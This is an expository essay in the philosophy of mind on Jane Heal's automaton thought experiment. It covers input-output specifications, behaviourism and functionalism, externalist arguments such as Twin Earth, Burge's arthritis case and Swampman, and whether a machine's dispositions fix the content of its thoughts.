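# Heal's automaton: input-output dispositions, externalist content and the prediction of machine behaviour

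## Input-output dispositions, mental states and content

Heal's automaton is a thought experiment by the British philosopher Jane Heal in which an observer knows only what a machine would utter in response to what it receives. It raises the questions of whether such a machine could have thoughts whose content, or how they represent the world, depends on its surroundings, its history or the community around it, and whether knowing that content would help anyone predict what the machine will do. Both questions also apply to language models, which are trained networks that assign probabilities to the next piece of text given the text so far.

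### Specifying a machine by its inputs and outputs

An input-output disposition is a system's tendency to give a certain output if it receives a certain input after a certain history of inputs. The full set of a system's input-output dispositions is its input-output specification, and mathematically this is a function. Let A be the set of possible inputs, A* the set of all finite sequences of those inputs, and X the set of possible outputs. A deterministic system then has the specification

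f : A* → X

where f(w) is the output that the system gives on completing the sequence w.

For a system that works partly by chance, f assigns to each history a probability for every possible output. The history then has to include the system's own earlier outputs. Suppose a machine tosses a coin once, when switched on, and answers every question with the result, "heads" or "tails". Someone who looked only at the questions would give each answer a probability of one half every time, and would miss that the second answer always matches the first.

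A disposition covers what would happen as well as what does happen. Ned Block (1996), in *What is Functionalism?*, illustrates this with a bucket of water. Someone shouts "one" at the bucket twice, and an onlooker afterwards pairs the heat the bucket gave off or absorbed with the word "odd" for the first shout and "even" for the second. Under this pairing, the bucket matches a machine that counts shouts, but it lacks the machine's dispositions because nothing about the bucket ensures that a different input would have led to the output the machine would have given.

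For the same reason, observing a machine for a while does not reveal its whole specification. A lecture on digital circuits from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a box with two buttons and a light. For an hour, pressing 1 turns the light on and pressing 0 turns it off. A machine with two internal states would behave like that, and so would a larger machine that does something else once somebody presses 1 four times in a row. If there is no upper limit on the number of internal states, the experimenter can never be sure of having seen all of the machine's behaviour. If there is a limit, K, and the experimenter can reset the box, trying every sequence of K presses takes the machine through every state it can reach, and finitely many trials can settle the specification. With two buttons and a limit of ten states, that first round alone takes 1,024 sequences. An observer of a real machine has only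 a finite sample of f, which a philosopher can stipulate in full in a thought experiment.

Even the whole of f does not determine the machine's internal states. Block's simplest example is a counter with two states, S1 and S2, which receives only the input "1". In S1, a "1" makes it emit "odd" and move to S2. In S2, a "1" makes it emit "even" and move back to S1. A second counter produces the same outputs with four states, T0 to T3, which track the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by four. Each "1" moves it to the next state, or from T3 back to T0. It emits "odd" on reaching T1 or T3 and "even" on reaching T2 or T0.

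| Number of 1s received | State of the two-state counter | State of the four-state counter | Output of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | S2 | T1 | odd |
| 2 | S1 | T2 | even |
| 3 | S2 | T3 | odd |
| 4 | S1 | T0 | even |

The two counters always give the same outputs for the same inputs, so they have the same specification, and computer scientists call them equivalent. But their internal states differ. The two-state counter is in the same state after two inputs as after four, while the four-state counter is in T2 after two and T0 after four. An engineer has no reason to care about this difference. Course material from Stony Brook University shows how to merge states that no test can tell apart, and merging T0 with T2 and T1 with T3 turns the larger counter into the smaller one. The specification thus determines the smallest machine that could do the job, but not whether a given machine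 is the smallest one.

### Behaviourism, functionalism and mechanism

Philosophers disagree about whether a difference of this kind, which no outside test could reveal, can matter to what a system thinks or feels. Behaviourists say it cannot. Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, divides philosophical behaviourism into two claims. The first, about language, is that statements about mental states translate into statements about behaviour and dispositions to behave. The second, about what exists, is that having a mental state consists only in having and exercising such dispositions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), a behaviourist takes "Henry has a toothache" to mean something like "Henry is disposed to moan and to rub his jaw".

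Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both made the standard objection to behaviourism in 1957: no mental state leads to any particular behaviour by itself. A man who believes that it will rain may leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. People in terrible pain sometimes hide it, and good actors produce pain behaviour without being in pain. A behaviourist can add "unless he wants to get wet" to the definition of the belief, but this brings in a desire, which can't be defined without mentioning beliefs in turn. Schlosser calls this the circularity problem and reports wide agreement that it is the most damaging problem for behaviourism.

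Functionalists hold that a mental state is the state it is because of its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states, so their definitions include the connections that caused trouble for behaviourists. In a deliberately crude version, pain is a state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to cause the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire for the state to end, and wincing or moaning. This definition mentions a belief and a desire, so it looks as circular as the behaviourist's patch. David Lewis removed the circularity with a method from the logician Frank Ramsey. One writes down the whole theory of how the states interact, replaces every mental term in it with a variable, and asserts that there are states which stand in those relations. Being in pain is then being in the state that fills pain's place in the theory.

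Block shows the method at work on the two-state counter:

x is in S1 if and only if there are states P and Q such that (a) anything in P that receives "1" emits "odd" and goes into Q, (b) anything in Q that receives "1" emits "even" and goes into P, and (c) x is in P.

The definition is not circular, because neither "S1" nor "S2" appears after "if and only if". It explicitly names only inputs and outputs, and Block acknowledges in *Troubles with Functionalism* that this keeps functionalists close to behaviourists. But the definition also requires inner states with a certain causal structure, and no behaviourist translation does. Teaching notes for MIT's *24.09 Minds and Machines* make the same point with a vending machine, whose functional type depends on how its inner states lead to one another as well as on which coins bring out a Coke.

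Applied to the counters, the functionalist method only partly separates them. A definition that requires four different inner states, each leading to the next, fits the four-state counter and excludes the two-state one. But the four-state counter also satisfies Block's two-state definition if "being in T0 or T2" counts as a single state and "being in T1 or T3" as another. A functionalist who wants that definition to exclude the four-state counter needs some restriction on what counts as a state.

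Each counter is also in exactly one state at a time, whereas a person believes, wants and feels many things at once. Early functionalists such as Hilary Putnam nevertheless identified mental states with the states of such machines, usually ones that change state with certain probabilities. Most functionalists today instead define mental states using a psychological theory, either common sense or a scientific one.

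A functional description still leaves out the mechanism. The states of the two-state counter could be positions of gears or voltages in a circuit. Two people could also run the counter, each following one of its two rules. Block adds that the description does not exclude an immaterial soul as operator, provided the soul follows the table. Someone who knows the full mechanism can work out the functional organisation from it, and the specification f from that, but neither inference works in reverse.

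Schlosser has tried to redraw the line between behaviourism and functionalism. Most philosophers of dispositions now accept that a disposition has a causal basis, an inner property that produces the behaviour in the right circumstances, as the molecular structure of a glass makes it break when struck. Schlosser argues that if behaviourists let the variables in a Ramsey-style definition stand for the causal bases of behavioural dispositions, they can escape the circle exactly as functionalists do. He takes the main difference between the views to be the behaviourist's refusal to admit mental representations, and he rejects behaviourism for that refusal. The appeal to causal bases may well work, but it requires knowing more about a machine than its input-output function f, which pairs histories with outputs and leaves out what happens between them.

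### Content and supervenience

Believing that it will snow tomorrow and wanting it to snow tomorrow are different mental states with the same content. Believing that it will snow and believing that it will rain are the same kind of state, belief, with different contents. The content is the claim about the world, and the belief is true or false depending on whether that claim is true. The state, which has the content, begins and ends at certain times, has causes and effects, and, if materialists are right, is somewhere in the brain. The claim that it will snow has none of these features.

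A slip in another of Block's machines shows that specifying the function f does not give a machine's outputs content. This version of the counter accepts both "0" and "1", and because it starts in S1, it emits "odd" if its first input is a "0". Block remarks that the machine is then wrong, since it has not yet received an odd number of 1s. This is right only if "odd" means odd. As a mere noise, the output is just the value of f for that history, which cannot be mistaken, so anyone who calls it false has already given it a content.

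Much therefore depends on how one describes the inputs and outputs. Philosophers call a description "short-arm" if it stops at the surface of the system, with signals arriving at the sensors and sounds or movements leaving, and "long-arm" if it includes the objects involved, such as lemons, water and fire engines. Because a long-arm specification already includes the surroundings, whether dispositions are enough for content that depends on the surroundings is a serious question only for a short-arm one. From here on, "input-output specification" means the short-arm kind.

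Philosophers state such claims of dependence in terms of supervenience. Properties of kind A supervene on properties of kind B if there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies El Greco's *View of Toledo* down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours as the original, because that arrangement supervenes on the molecules. But the copy need not have the same price, and it is not by El Greco, so price and authorship do not supervene on the molecules of the canvas.

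The word "can" in the definition is essential. If no two things happen to differ in A without differing in B, that alone does not make A supervene on B. The necessity may be logical, or it may come only from the laws of nature. The relation also need not hold in both directions, as the counters illustrate. Given the laws of nature, machines with different dispositions must differ somewhere inside, but machines can differ inside and still share every disposition.

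### Externalism and internalism

In *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, Gertler (2012) frames the dispute about content as whether the property of having a thought with a certain content, such as the thought that water quenches thirst, supervenes on properties intrinsic to the thinker. Internalists hold that it does, while externalists hold that the content of at least some thoughts depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, history or community. Gertler cites a 2009 survey in which a bare majority of philosophers counted themselves externalists.

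Externalists claim that people's surroundings help to determine what the content of their thoughts is, as well as causing them to have those thoughts, which nobody disputes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* calls this dependence "constitutive". The philosopher Donald Davidson compared it to sunburn. Two patches of reddened skin might match cell for cell, but only a patch that the sun produced is sunburn. An externalist can still accept that thoughts are in the head, just as sunburn is on the skin even though it depends on the sun for being what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* uses the example to make this point, because externalism is commonly misread as denying it. The arguments for externalism, of which Putnam's "Twin Earth" is the best known, are separate from its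 definition.

Wide content is content as externalists understand it, which two internal duplicates may not share. Some philosophers accept wide content and also propose narrow content, which internal duplicates must share. Functionalism is compatible with either, since long-arm definitions yield wide content and short-arm definitions are meant to yield narrow content. Block observes that no account of narrow content has gained wide recognition.

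Gertler doubts that the dispute is real, because she finds no way of drawing the line between internal and external that classifies all the familiar views correctly. Katalin Farkas points out that if "internal" means "physical and inside the skin", then Descartes, the standard example of an internalist, cannot be one, because he held that the mind is not physical. This is a fair complaint about theories of human minds, but it has less force for an imagined automaton, since whoever writes its short-arm specification has to draw the boundary by deciding where signals enter and utterances leave.

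Once the boundary is fixed, two machines that are alike inside will respond alike to the same signals, so a machine's dispositions supervene on its intrinsic properties. Supervenience is transitive, so if all content supervened on dispositions, it would also supervene on intrinsic properties, which externalists deny. If externalism is true of machines, then two machines could have the same f and still differ in what their words are about. Their dispositions would not determine which wide content they have, though a machine with the right dispositions may still have wide content. An internalist may also have to look beyond f. A two-state and a four-state counter can have the same f, so if content depends on inner organisation, two machines with the same f may have different thoughts, or one may have thoughts and the other none.

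Heal is also party to a dispute about how people grasp the contents of one another's thoughts. Theory theorists hold that we understand other minds by applying a largely tacit theory of mental states. Simulation theorists, with whom philosophers usually group Heal, hold that we do it by recreating the other person's thinking in our own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), all theory theorists assume that psychological concepts serve mainly to predict and explain what others do. On that assumption, wide content seems unnecessary in the automaton's case, since anyone who has the whole of f can work out each output, or its probability, without knowing what the machine's words are about.

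## Heal's automaton

In its barest form, Heal's automaton is a machine described only by its dispositions to utter sentences, which are given by its input-output specification f. In *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, Heal (1994) sets out the dispute that the case bears on but does not mention the automaton. The two arguments below are therefore reconstructions from the bare description, not Heal's own verdict on the machine.

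### The machine's sentences

Because f is a short-arm specification, "uttering a sentence" here means only producing a string of sounds or letters that has the form of a sentence.

Suppose that two machines share one specification f. Somebody types "Which family does the robin belong to?" and each prints "The robin belongs to the thrush family". British engineers built one machine, and they use "robin" for the small red-breasted bird of British gardens. Engineers in Ohio built the other, and they use the word for a larger American bird, which is a thrush. Ornithologists now class the British robin with the flycatchers. If each machine's word refers to the bird that its makers call a robin, the Ohio machine's sentence is true and the British machine's is false. An observer who knew all of f could predict both printouts without being able to tell which was true.

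The example concerns what the sentence means, which is a separate question from whether either machine thinks anything about robins. A field guide can contain the same sentence with the same meaning, and nobody thinks the book has beliefs about birds.

The input histories that f covers are sequences of signals, such as keystrokes, not the kind of history that externalists have in mind. The function gives the machine's response to every possible sequence, but it does not record which sequence actually occurred or what caused it. The same thousand keystrokes might come from a birdwatcher describing what she can see from her window or from a program that generates text at random, and the machine's next utterance would be the same in both cases.

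### An incomplete description or an isolated machine

"Specified only by its dispositions" can mean either that the description leaves out the machine's surroundings and history, or that the machine has no relevant surroundings or history.

In Davidson's example of sunburn, a cell-by-cell description of red skin leaves open whether the skin is sunburnt, so it would be a mistake to infer from the description that it isn't. That conclusion would be correct if the skin had never been in the sun.

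There are also two conclusions that someone might draw about the automaton. One is that its dispositions do not determine which thoughts it has. The other is that it has no thoughts. Some notation helps to keep them apart. Let C(m) be the set of contents of the thoughts that a machine m has, and let M be the automaton. Then the claim that dispositions do not determine thoughts is

there are possible machines m and n, both with specification f, such that C(m) ≠ C(n)

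and the claim that the automaton has no thoughts is

C(M) = ∅.

Neither claim implies the other. Both would be true if M had no thoughts while some other machine with the same f had thoughts about robins. If no possible machine with this f had any thoughts, the automaton would have none, but f would still determine the thoughts of every machine that had it, because all of them would have none.

### Whether dispositions determine which thoughts the machine has

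The argument that they do not has four premises.

1. The description gives f and leaves out the machine's surroundings, history and community.
2. Machines with the same f can differ in these respects.
3. At least one possible machine with this f has thoughts.
4. The content of some of those thoughts depends on surroundings, history or community, in such a way that a machine with the same f in a different setting would not have thoughts with that content.

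It follows that two machines could both have f and differ in what they think.

Nobody is likely to dispute that the description is incomplete, or that machines with the same f can be in different places. Both claims follow from specifying inputs and outputs in the short-arm way. The claim about dependence on the setting applies externalism to a machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content*, the best-known arguments for externalism typically compare physically identical individuals in different physical or social settings. The two machines in this argument need only share f and could have quite different circuits, so its conclusion is easier to reach than that of the classic cases.

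The argument assumes that a machine with this f could have thoughts, which is easy to miss. A critic of machine thought who relies on the argument has to grant this premise, at least for the sake of argument, and so cannot use the result as evidence that such dispositions never go with thought.

An internalist could accept the conclusion too. The same encyclopedia entry mentions a suggestion by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, and a similar one by Farkas, that internalism can be understood as the view that content supervenes on phenomenal states (what a thinker's experience is like), where these do not depend on the environment. The function f does not specify what a machine experiences, so unless f somehow guarantees experiences of a certain kind, an internalist of this sort will also hold that two machines with the same f might differ in what they think. For an externalist, even full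 information about what is inside the two robin machines, including any experiences they have, would not reveal which bird each sentence is about.

### Whether the machine has any thoughts

This does not show that the automaton has no thoughts. If the description merely leaves out where the machine is and what has happened to it, the machine may be in regular contact with birds, ornithologists and speakers of English. Anyone who concludes that it has no thoughts because the description does not mention its surroundings repeats the mistake about the red skin.

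The stronger conclusion requires an isolated machine, and two further premises about thought.

1. The machine has had no contact with the things its words would be about, either directly or through a community that uses those words.
2. Thinking about a thing, or about a kind of thing, requires some such contact.
3. Every thought is about something that requires contact, or else nothing can have thoughts of any other sort without also having some thoughts that do require it.

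Some externalists accept a version of the premise about contact. On Putnam's view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, words for natural kinds such as "water" and "gold" mean what they do because speakers interact causally with those kinds, and the words could not have those meanings without that interaction. If that is right, an isolated machine that prints "Gold does not rust" has not said anything about gold, even though the string looks like a true English sentence.

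But this covers only words for natural kinds, which seems to be the weakest point in the argument. The same machine may also print "Seven is a prime number", and nobody has causal contact with the number seven. Externalism about the content of some thoughts does not rule out that the machine has thoughts about arithmetic. To rule those out too, one has to hold either that all content depends on contact with the world, which is hard to reconcile with mathematics, or that nothing could understand numbers unless it could also think about ordinary things it might count. The second claim may well be true, but it is about how concepts are related, and one would have to argue for it separately.

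The premise about contact also has opponents. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by pure chance, an exact physical duplicate of a person, whom philosophers call Swampman. He has no history, so if content depends on history, he has no contentful states, at least at first. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* calls philosophers "Swampman intuitionists" if they think that he would have such states and that any theory of content that denies this is mistaken. They point to how much he shares with an ordinary person, including eyes, hands, organs and senses. This is a much weaker reason to attribute content to the isolated automaton, which is sure to share only a pattern of utterances with a person.

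Swampman also shows that a lack of history does not last. He is surrounded by trees and water as soon as he exists, and within a day he has interacted with both. The same would be true of an automaton switched on in a garden and connected to a camera. An externalist who denies thoughts to the newly formed machine then has to explain how much contact with its surroundings it needs, and what kind. Even in the human case, philosophers disagree about which setting matters when a thinker's setting changes. Heal (1998), replying to the philosopher Michael Tye, reports Tye's claim that externalists should allow that the content of a memory involving natural kinds does not depend on the setting in which the person acquired it.

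It is also difficult to describe a machine that is isolated in the required sense. Almost any actual machine that produced apt English sentences in long conversations would do so because English speakers had built it for that purpose or supplied it with text, and it would therefore be connected to their community. The automaton is isolated only if f came about by chance or its makers attached no meaning to the strings. A thought experiment can stipulate this, but a conclusion that depends on it will not apply to a machine that people built to talk to them. The connection does not guarantee that such a machine thinks, however, since Putnam's condition is necessary but not sufficient for meaning.

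### What dispositions can exclude

Heal's work on human thought suggests that dispositions bear on content even if they do not determine it. In a lecture published in O'Hear's *Current Issues in Philosophy of Mind* (1998), she imagines an investment expert called Charles, who infers from "Base rate will rise" that share prices will fall. Charles then wonders, "What if base rate were to rise?" He should come to believe that if it were to rise, share prices would fall. Heal argues that if he regularly failed to do so, we would no longer be entitled to say that he was wondering about base rate.

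Brain damage can split abilities that normally go together, so Heal does not claim that such a failure is provably impossible. She holds that ordinary psychological concepts fit the normal case, in which someone who can think about a subject can both believe and suppose things about it, and can draw matching consequences from the beliefs and the suppositions.

She proposes this as a constraint on what people think, so applying it to a machine is an additional step, but f contains everything the comparison requires. An observer tells the automaton that base rate has risen and asks what will happen to shares, then resets it and asks what would happen to shares if base rate were to rise. If the answers do not match across many such pairs of questions, the machine's phrase "base rate" does not stand for base rate in its thinking, however fluent its sentences are. If they do match, the phrase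 may stand for base rate, but every other interpretation that preserves the same pattern of inference also remains possible. Both machines that print sentences about robins could pass this test, because each could reason equally well from "It is a robin" to "It is a bird".

A second constraint, in Heal's 1994 paper, connects belief with desire. A state can be the belief that something is the case only if it can end attempts to bring that thing about. Someone who wants the window shut, and comes to believe that it is shut, stops trying to shut it. The automaton can only produce sentences, so it cannot shut a window, but it could be disposed to keep asking someone to shut the window until it receives the input "The window is shut". Whether asking counts as trying is debatable. If it does not, a machine that can only utter sentences fails this constraint, and the reason for denying that it has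 beliefs would be its inability to act, which is independent of externalism.

Under these constraints, we can use the automaton's dispositions to rule out an interpretation of it, but we can't use them to decide between interpretations that fit f equally well. Whether the right dispositions would be enough for the machine to have any thoughts at all is a separate question. The standard test case for it is the lookup-table machine, which only retrieves stored replies.

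### The theory theorist as Heal's opponent

Heal's 1994 paper argues against theory theorists. In *What is Folk Psychology and Who Cares?*, Michael (2009) illustrates the everyday ability in dispute with the example of a man who hides behind a statue of Gustav Mahler while his boss walks past on the way to a meeting. A colleague who sees this understands at once that the man wants to miss the meeting and believes that the boss cannot see through statues. According to theory theorists, the colleague applies laws that link beliefs and desires to one another, to perception and to behaviour.

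Heal (2003), in *Replication and Functionalism*, describes and opposes a closely related approach, which she calls the functional strategy. On this approach, we view other people as we view stars, clouds or geological formations, as complex objects whose behaviour we want to anticipate but whose insides we cannot see. We therefore observe their behaviour and form hypotheses about how their insides are arranged. An observer who knew the whole of the automaton's f would be in the best position that outside observation could provide.

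In the 1994 paper, Heal explains why a good record of prediction does not refute the theory theorist. Heal uses Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge, which he developed from a suggestion by Gareth Evans. On this account, a person tacitly knows a theory if each of its propositions corresponds to an element inside the person that helps to cause the person's conclusions, and if the causal pattern among these elements matches the logical pattern of the theory. Heal imagines a person who predicts other people's heart rates by experimenting on a spare heart that she carries with her. Each feature of the heart, such as its size or the resilience of its muscle, affects a whole group of her predictions, as an axiom of a written theory would, so by Davies's account she has a tacit theory of hearts.

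Heal uses the spare heart against a popular version of simulation theory, which says that we predict other people by feeding pretend beliefs into our own reasoning machinery and noting what comes out. If the heart counts as a tacit theory, so does our reasoning machinery, and then simulation is not a rival to theory. Her reasoning also applies to the automaton. If the observer carries a copy of a deterministic automaton and tries each message on the copy first, she will predict every utterance correctly, and on Davies's account she has a tacit theory of the machine. But she doesn't need to know anything about robins or share prices, or even that the strings are in English.

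Such an observer can think about the machine's states without thinking about what they represent. Heal holds that the theory theorist is committed to it being possible to do the same with people's thoughts. She thinks this seems to commit the theory theorist to identifying thoughts by properties other than what they are about, such as something like their syntax, or "senses" that an internalist could characterise. If externalism is true, identifying thoughts this way does not capture which thoughts they are, and the observer with the copy has not found out what the automaton thinks, if it thinks anything. Heal herself believes that we currently have no way to think about thoughts except by their content.

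Heal presents this appeal to externalism as a gesture towards an argument, and it has a gap. A theory theorist could let the tacit theory include laws about wide content. One law might be that people who believe that p, and believe that p implies q, tend to believe that q, where ordinary sentences specify the beliefs. This law does not require content to be internal. Heal would probably reply that such laws are too general to yield particular predictions. She is willing to grant that people know general truths about how beliefs and desires lead to action, but she denies that they have a theory of what specific beliefs and desires will lead to. She says that one has to work that out by entertaining the thoughts oneself and thinking through what follows from them. She develops this idea as co-cognition.

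Her objection also has a limited scope. In *Simulation, Theory and Content*, Heal (2003) argues that simulation must be central in dealing with the contents of other people's mental states, but is much less clearly relevant to anything other than content. A theory of how long the automaton takes to answer, or of which faults make it repeat itself, would not conflict with her view.

The thought experiment favours the theory theorist by giving the observer f. Heal suggests that, for people, there may be no humanly knowable theory that would predict their particular thoughts, though she does not try to prove this in the 1994 paper. If each message to the automaton consists of 100 characters, each one of 26 letters or a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰ possible first messages, or about 10¹⁴³, so no one could know f as a list. An observer without a copy of the machine would need a much shorter rule that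 generates its answers, or another way to anticipate them. An interpretation of what the machine's sentences are about might then be useful, even though f makes it unnecessary in principle.

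## What externalism requires beyond dispositions

To interpret the automaton's sentences, an observer needs facts that f leaves out, and externalists disagree about which ones. The candidates include the substances around the machine, how a community uses its words, the speakers who passed a name on to it, and the evolution or learning that produced its responses.

### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagines a distant planet almost exactly like Earth, down to inhabitants who speak English. The liquid in its lakes and oceans is not H₂O but a compound whose long formula he abbreviates to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell XYZ from water. It tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the inhabitants call it "water".

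Putnam sets the story in 1750, before chemists on either planet knew what these liquids consisted of. Oscar₁ lives on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth, and they may have exactly the same feelings and inner monologue. Even so, Oscar₁'s word "water" refers to H₂O and Oscar₂'s refers to XYZ, although their scientists would have needed about fifty years to discover this.

His explanation starts from how people introduce such words. Someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" assumes that the glass contains the same liquid as most of what speakers around her have called "water". Anything else is water only if it is the same liquid. Whether two samples are the same liquid depends on their chemistry, so a whole population can get it wrong. If a traveller had brought a bottle of XYZ to London in 1750, Londoners would have mistakenly called it "water".

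Besides the speaker's dispositions, then, externalism requires that the community have access to samples of the liquid and that those samples share a nature. The speaker need not be able to recognise them. Putnam admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees are the same, yet his word "elm" applies only to elms.

Like the machines that printed sentences about robins, two machines, one built on each planet, could share f and both print "The lake is full of water". One sentence would be about H₂O and the other about XYZ. Neither machine has to go near a lake, because its makers have done so. An isolated machine's sentence would be about neither liquid.

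Machines make a clearer example than people do. Human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar₂ could not be an exact physical copy of Oscar₁. Putnam remarks that his stories do not depend on exact copies, and two machines that share f but contain no water avoid the problem in any case.

Putnam's conclusion is about words, and he thinks it absurd to think that the twins' psychological states differ at all. Tyler Burge extended the conclusion to thoughts. Macdonald (1998), in *Externalism and Norms*, explains the extra step by arguing that a sincere person says what she believes, so if the twins say different things, they also believe different things. This step is less secure for a machine, because it works only if the machine has beliefs for its sentences to express.

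### Arthritis and the usage of a community

*Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) uses arthritis as its example rather than an unfamiliar liquid. A man has had arthritis for years and believes many true things about it, such as that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man gives up his belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

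Burge then imagines the same man living the same life, up to the moment he tells the doctor about his fear, in a community that uses "arthritis" more broadly. Doctors and dictionaries there also apply the word to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. His body is the same, and so are the sounds he hears and makes. But nobody in this community uses "arthritis" to mean arthritis, and Burge sees no way for the man to have picked up the notion. He concludes that the man has no belief that he has arthritis in his thigh, and probably no beliefs about arthritis at all.

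The things Burge lists as staying the same include the man's dispositions to behave and any states between his inputs and outputs, described without mentioning content. If Burge is right, we could not tell from f, or even from a complete circuit diagram of the automaton, which disease its word "arthritis" stands for.

The man must also belong to a community with a settled use of the word. His readiness to accept correction is part of the reason for thinking that he means what his doctor means. This readiness is an input-output disposition, so f includes it. An observer can test for it by telling the automaton that arthritis affects only joints and seeing whether it withdraws its earlier claim. If correction never has an effect, there is less reason to think the machine is using the community's word. But f does not determine which community that is, because the same machine would accept correction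 from either set of doctors.

Some philosophers reject Burge's reading of the case. McKinsey argues in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'* that the argument does not come close to showing what both internalists and externalists have taken it to show. An internalist might say that the man has his own concept, which covers ailments of the thigh, and that he expresses the same true belief in both communities. On this reading, the doctor has taught him something about English but nothing about his illness. The reading is possible, but it fits badly with the man's response, which is to give up his belief and look for another diagnosis.

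### Names and chains of speakers

A person can also talk about someone she has never met and knows hardly anything about. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for Semantics for Psychology*, mentions someone who picks up the name "Napoleon" from another speaker. She can then refer to Napoleon even if she has few beliefs about him and most are false. If a name referred to whoever best fitted the speaker's beliefs, her "Napoleon" might well refer to somebody else.

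On a causal theory of names, her word refers to Napoleon because a chain of speakers connects her use of it to him. Block acknowledges that no detailed version of the theory is widely accepted, but he expects its central idea to play some part in any successful account of reference. He also suggests that it could cover Burge's case, if the chain behind an ordinary speaker's use of "arthritis" runs through people who know more about the disease.

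Externalism also requires that a causal chain really connect the machine's words to the things they refer to. Suppose one team of engineers fills a machine with sentences from a history of France. A second team, on a planet where no one has heard of France, fills another machine with sentences from a novel that happens to match the history word for word. The two machines have the same input-output function f, but "Napoleon" in the first machine's printouts traces back to a Corsican general, while in the second's it traces back only to a character the novelist invented.

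If copying a string were enough to pass on a name, a machine that people have supplied with text could easily meet this requirement. But a speaker who picks up a name normally intends to go on using it for the same person. If that intention is necessary, the machine's names cannot refer unless it has something like an intention, which copying strings will not provide. The same difficulty arises for language models, whose words come from human text.

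### Evolution and learning

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske ask a more basic question: how can an inner state be about anything, and so be capable of being wrong? Both look for the answer in the past. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan distinguishes the evolution of a thinker's species from the development of the individual thinker, and holds that reference depends on both.

Evolution provides a standard for working properly. Millikan holds that an activity that has no purpose is not thinking, just as an organ that focuses light for no purpose is not an eye. Human beings have organs that are adaptations for forming concepts and settling on beliefs. A creature without such adaptations would have no correct or incorrect way of using its brain, so it would think neither truly nor falsely, and she infers that it would not think at all.

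Automata have not evolved, but they may have designers and predecessors. Millikan counts 1969 Plymouth Valiants as a rough "real kind", a group whose members resemble one another for a reason, so that we can learn about the rest by examining one. Machines from one production line would also form such a kind, and their makers' purposes would determine which outputs count as malfunctions. It is harder to say whether a purpose that comes from its makers can give a machine thoughts of its own, and a machine that came together by accident would lack even that purpose.

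Dretske's account relies on learning within a single lifetime. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, reconstructs it as follows. A state N in a bird's brain tends to be active when flies are nearby. When the bird pecks while N is active, it often gets food, and reinforcement gradually gives N control over pecking. N triggers each later peck, but it gained this control because its activity indicated flies. Dretske holds that N thereby acquires the function of indicating flies, and that it misrepresents when something other than a fly activates it.

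Buckner presents the account with a dilemma about how reliable the connection must be during learning. Dretske at first required that

P(F | N) = 1,

where F is the presence of a fly, so that N was never active without one. This gives N a definite content, but it rules out mistakes during learning, and real learners make plenty of them. If the probability may be lower than 1, N also indicates prey, houseflies and small dark moving specks to some degree, and the reinforcement does not show which of these N represents.

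For a machine, Dretske's account requires a history in which some inner state gained control over the outputs because of what it indicated. The function f describes neither the machine's inner states nor how they arose. Engineers might write one machine's responses by hand and let another learn the same responses by trial and error among birds. On Dretske's account, only the second machine has contents that come from learning, even if no one could tell the two machines apart by talking to them.

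### Swampman

Swampman, the exact duplicate that lightning produces by chance, is the hardest case for these historical views. In Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), the replica goes to Davidson's house, appears to greet his friends in English and seems to write philosophy articles. According to Davidson, it does not recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and it does not mean anything by "house", because it did not learn the sound in a setting that could have given it a meaning.

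Davidson's concern is that Swampman has no personal past. Millikan had already described such a double in 1984, but her concern was that it had no evolutionary past. The difference matters for machines. Davidson says in a footnote that an accidentally or artificially created object could think, and that Swampman only needs time to acquire a causal history. On Millikan's view, time spent among houses would not be enough, because Swampman also lacks the evolutionary background that determines how such experience fixes reference.

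*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes a variation on the case that makes it harder to fully maintain the opposite intuition, that Swampman has thoughts immediately. If he had appeared on a planet whose inhabitants speak a language with a different syntax, even defenders of this intuition would have trouble saying which contents his thoughts had, because much content depends on society. They could still say he had thoughts about the physical things around him. Their intuition therefore conflicts more with the claim that thought requires a history than with externalism in general.

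The dispute may also be only about the word "thinking". Millikan takes this suspicion seriously and compares the dispute with one in an anecdote of William James's. Some campers walked round a tree to see a squirrel, but it kept moving so that its belly always faced them. They argued about whether they had gone round the squirrel. They had been north, east, south and west of it but never behind it, although anyone who does the first usually does the second. Thinking likewise normally comes with an evolutionary past, a personal past, a certain inner wiring and reliable dealings with the world, and Swampman has only some of these.

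Millikan answers that the dispute is about more than a word, because human psychology is an empirical science of creatures who are alike through common descent. Swampman resembles Davidson because their insides match, but no law or process connects him with human beings in general. This argument seems a better reason for leaving him out of human psychology than for denying that he thinks. It also has little force against an automaton, since nobody proposed to include one in human psychology on grounds of descent.

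### Why content does not supervene on dispositions

Each of these views leads to the same general result. Let D(m) be the short-arm specification of a machine or person m, and let C(m), as before, be the set of contents of m's thoughts. If content supervened on dispositions, there would be a function g such that, for every possible m,

C(m) = g(D(m)).

Now take any pair from the examples, a and b, that share the specification f but differ in content:

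D(a) = D(b) = f and C(a) ≠ C(b).

Then g(f) would have to equal both C(a) and C(b), which is impossible because they differ. So no such function exists, and content does not supervene on dispositions.

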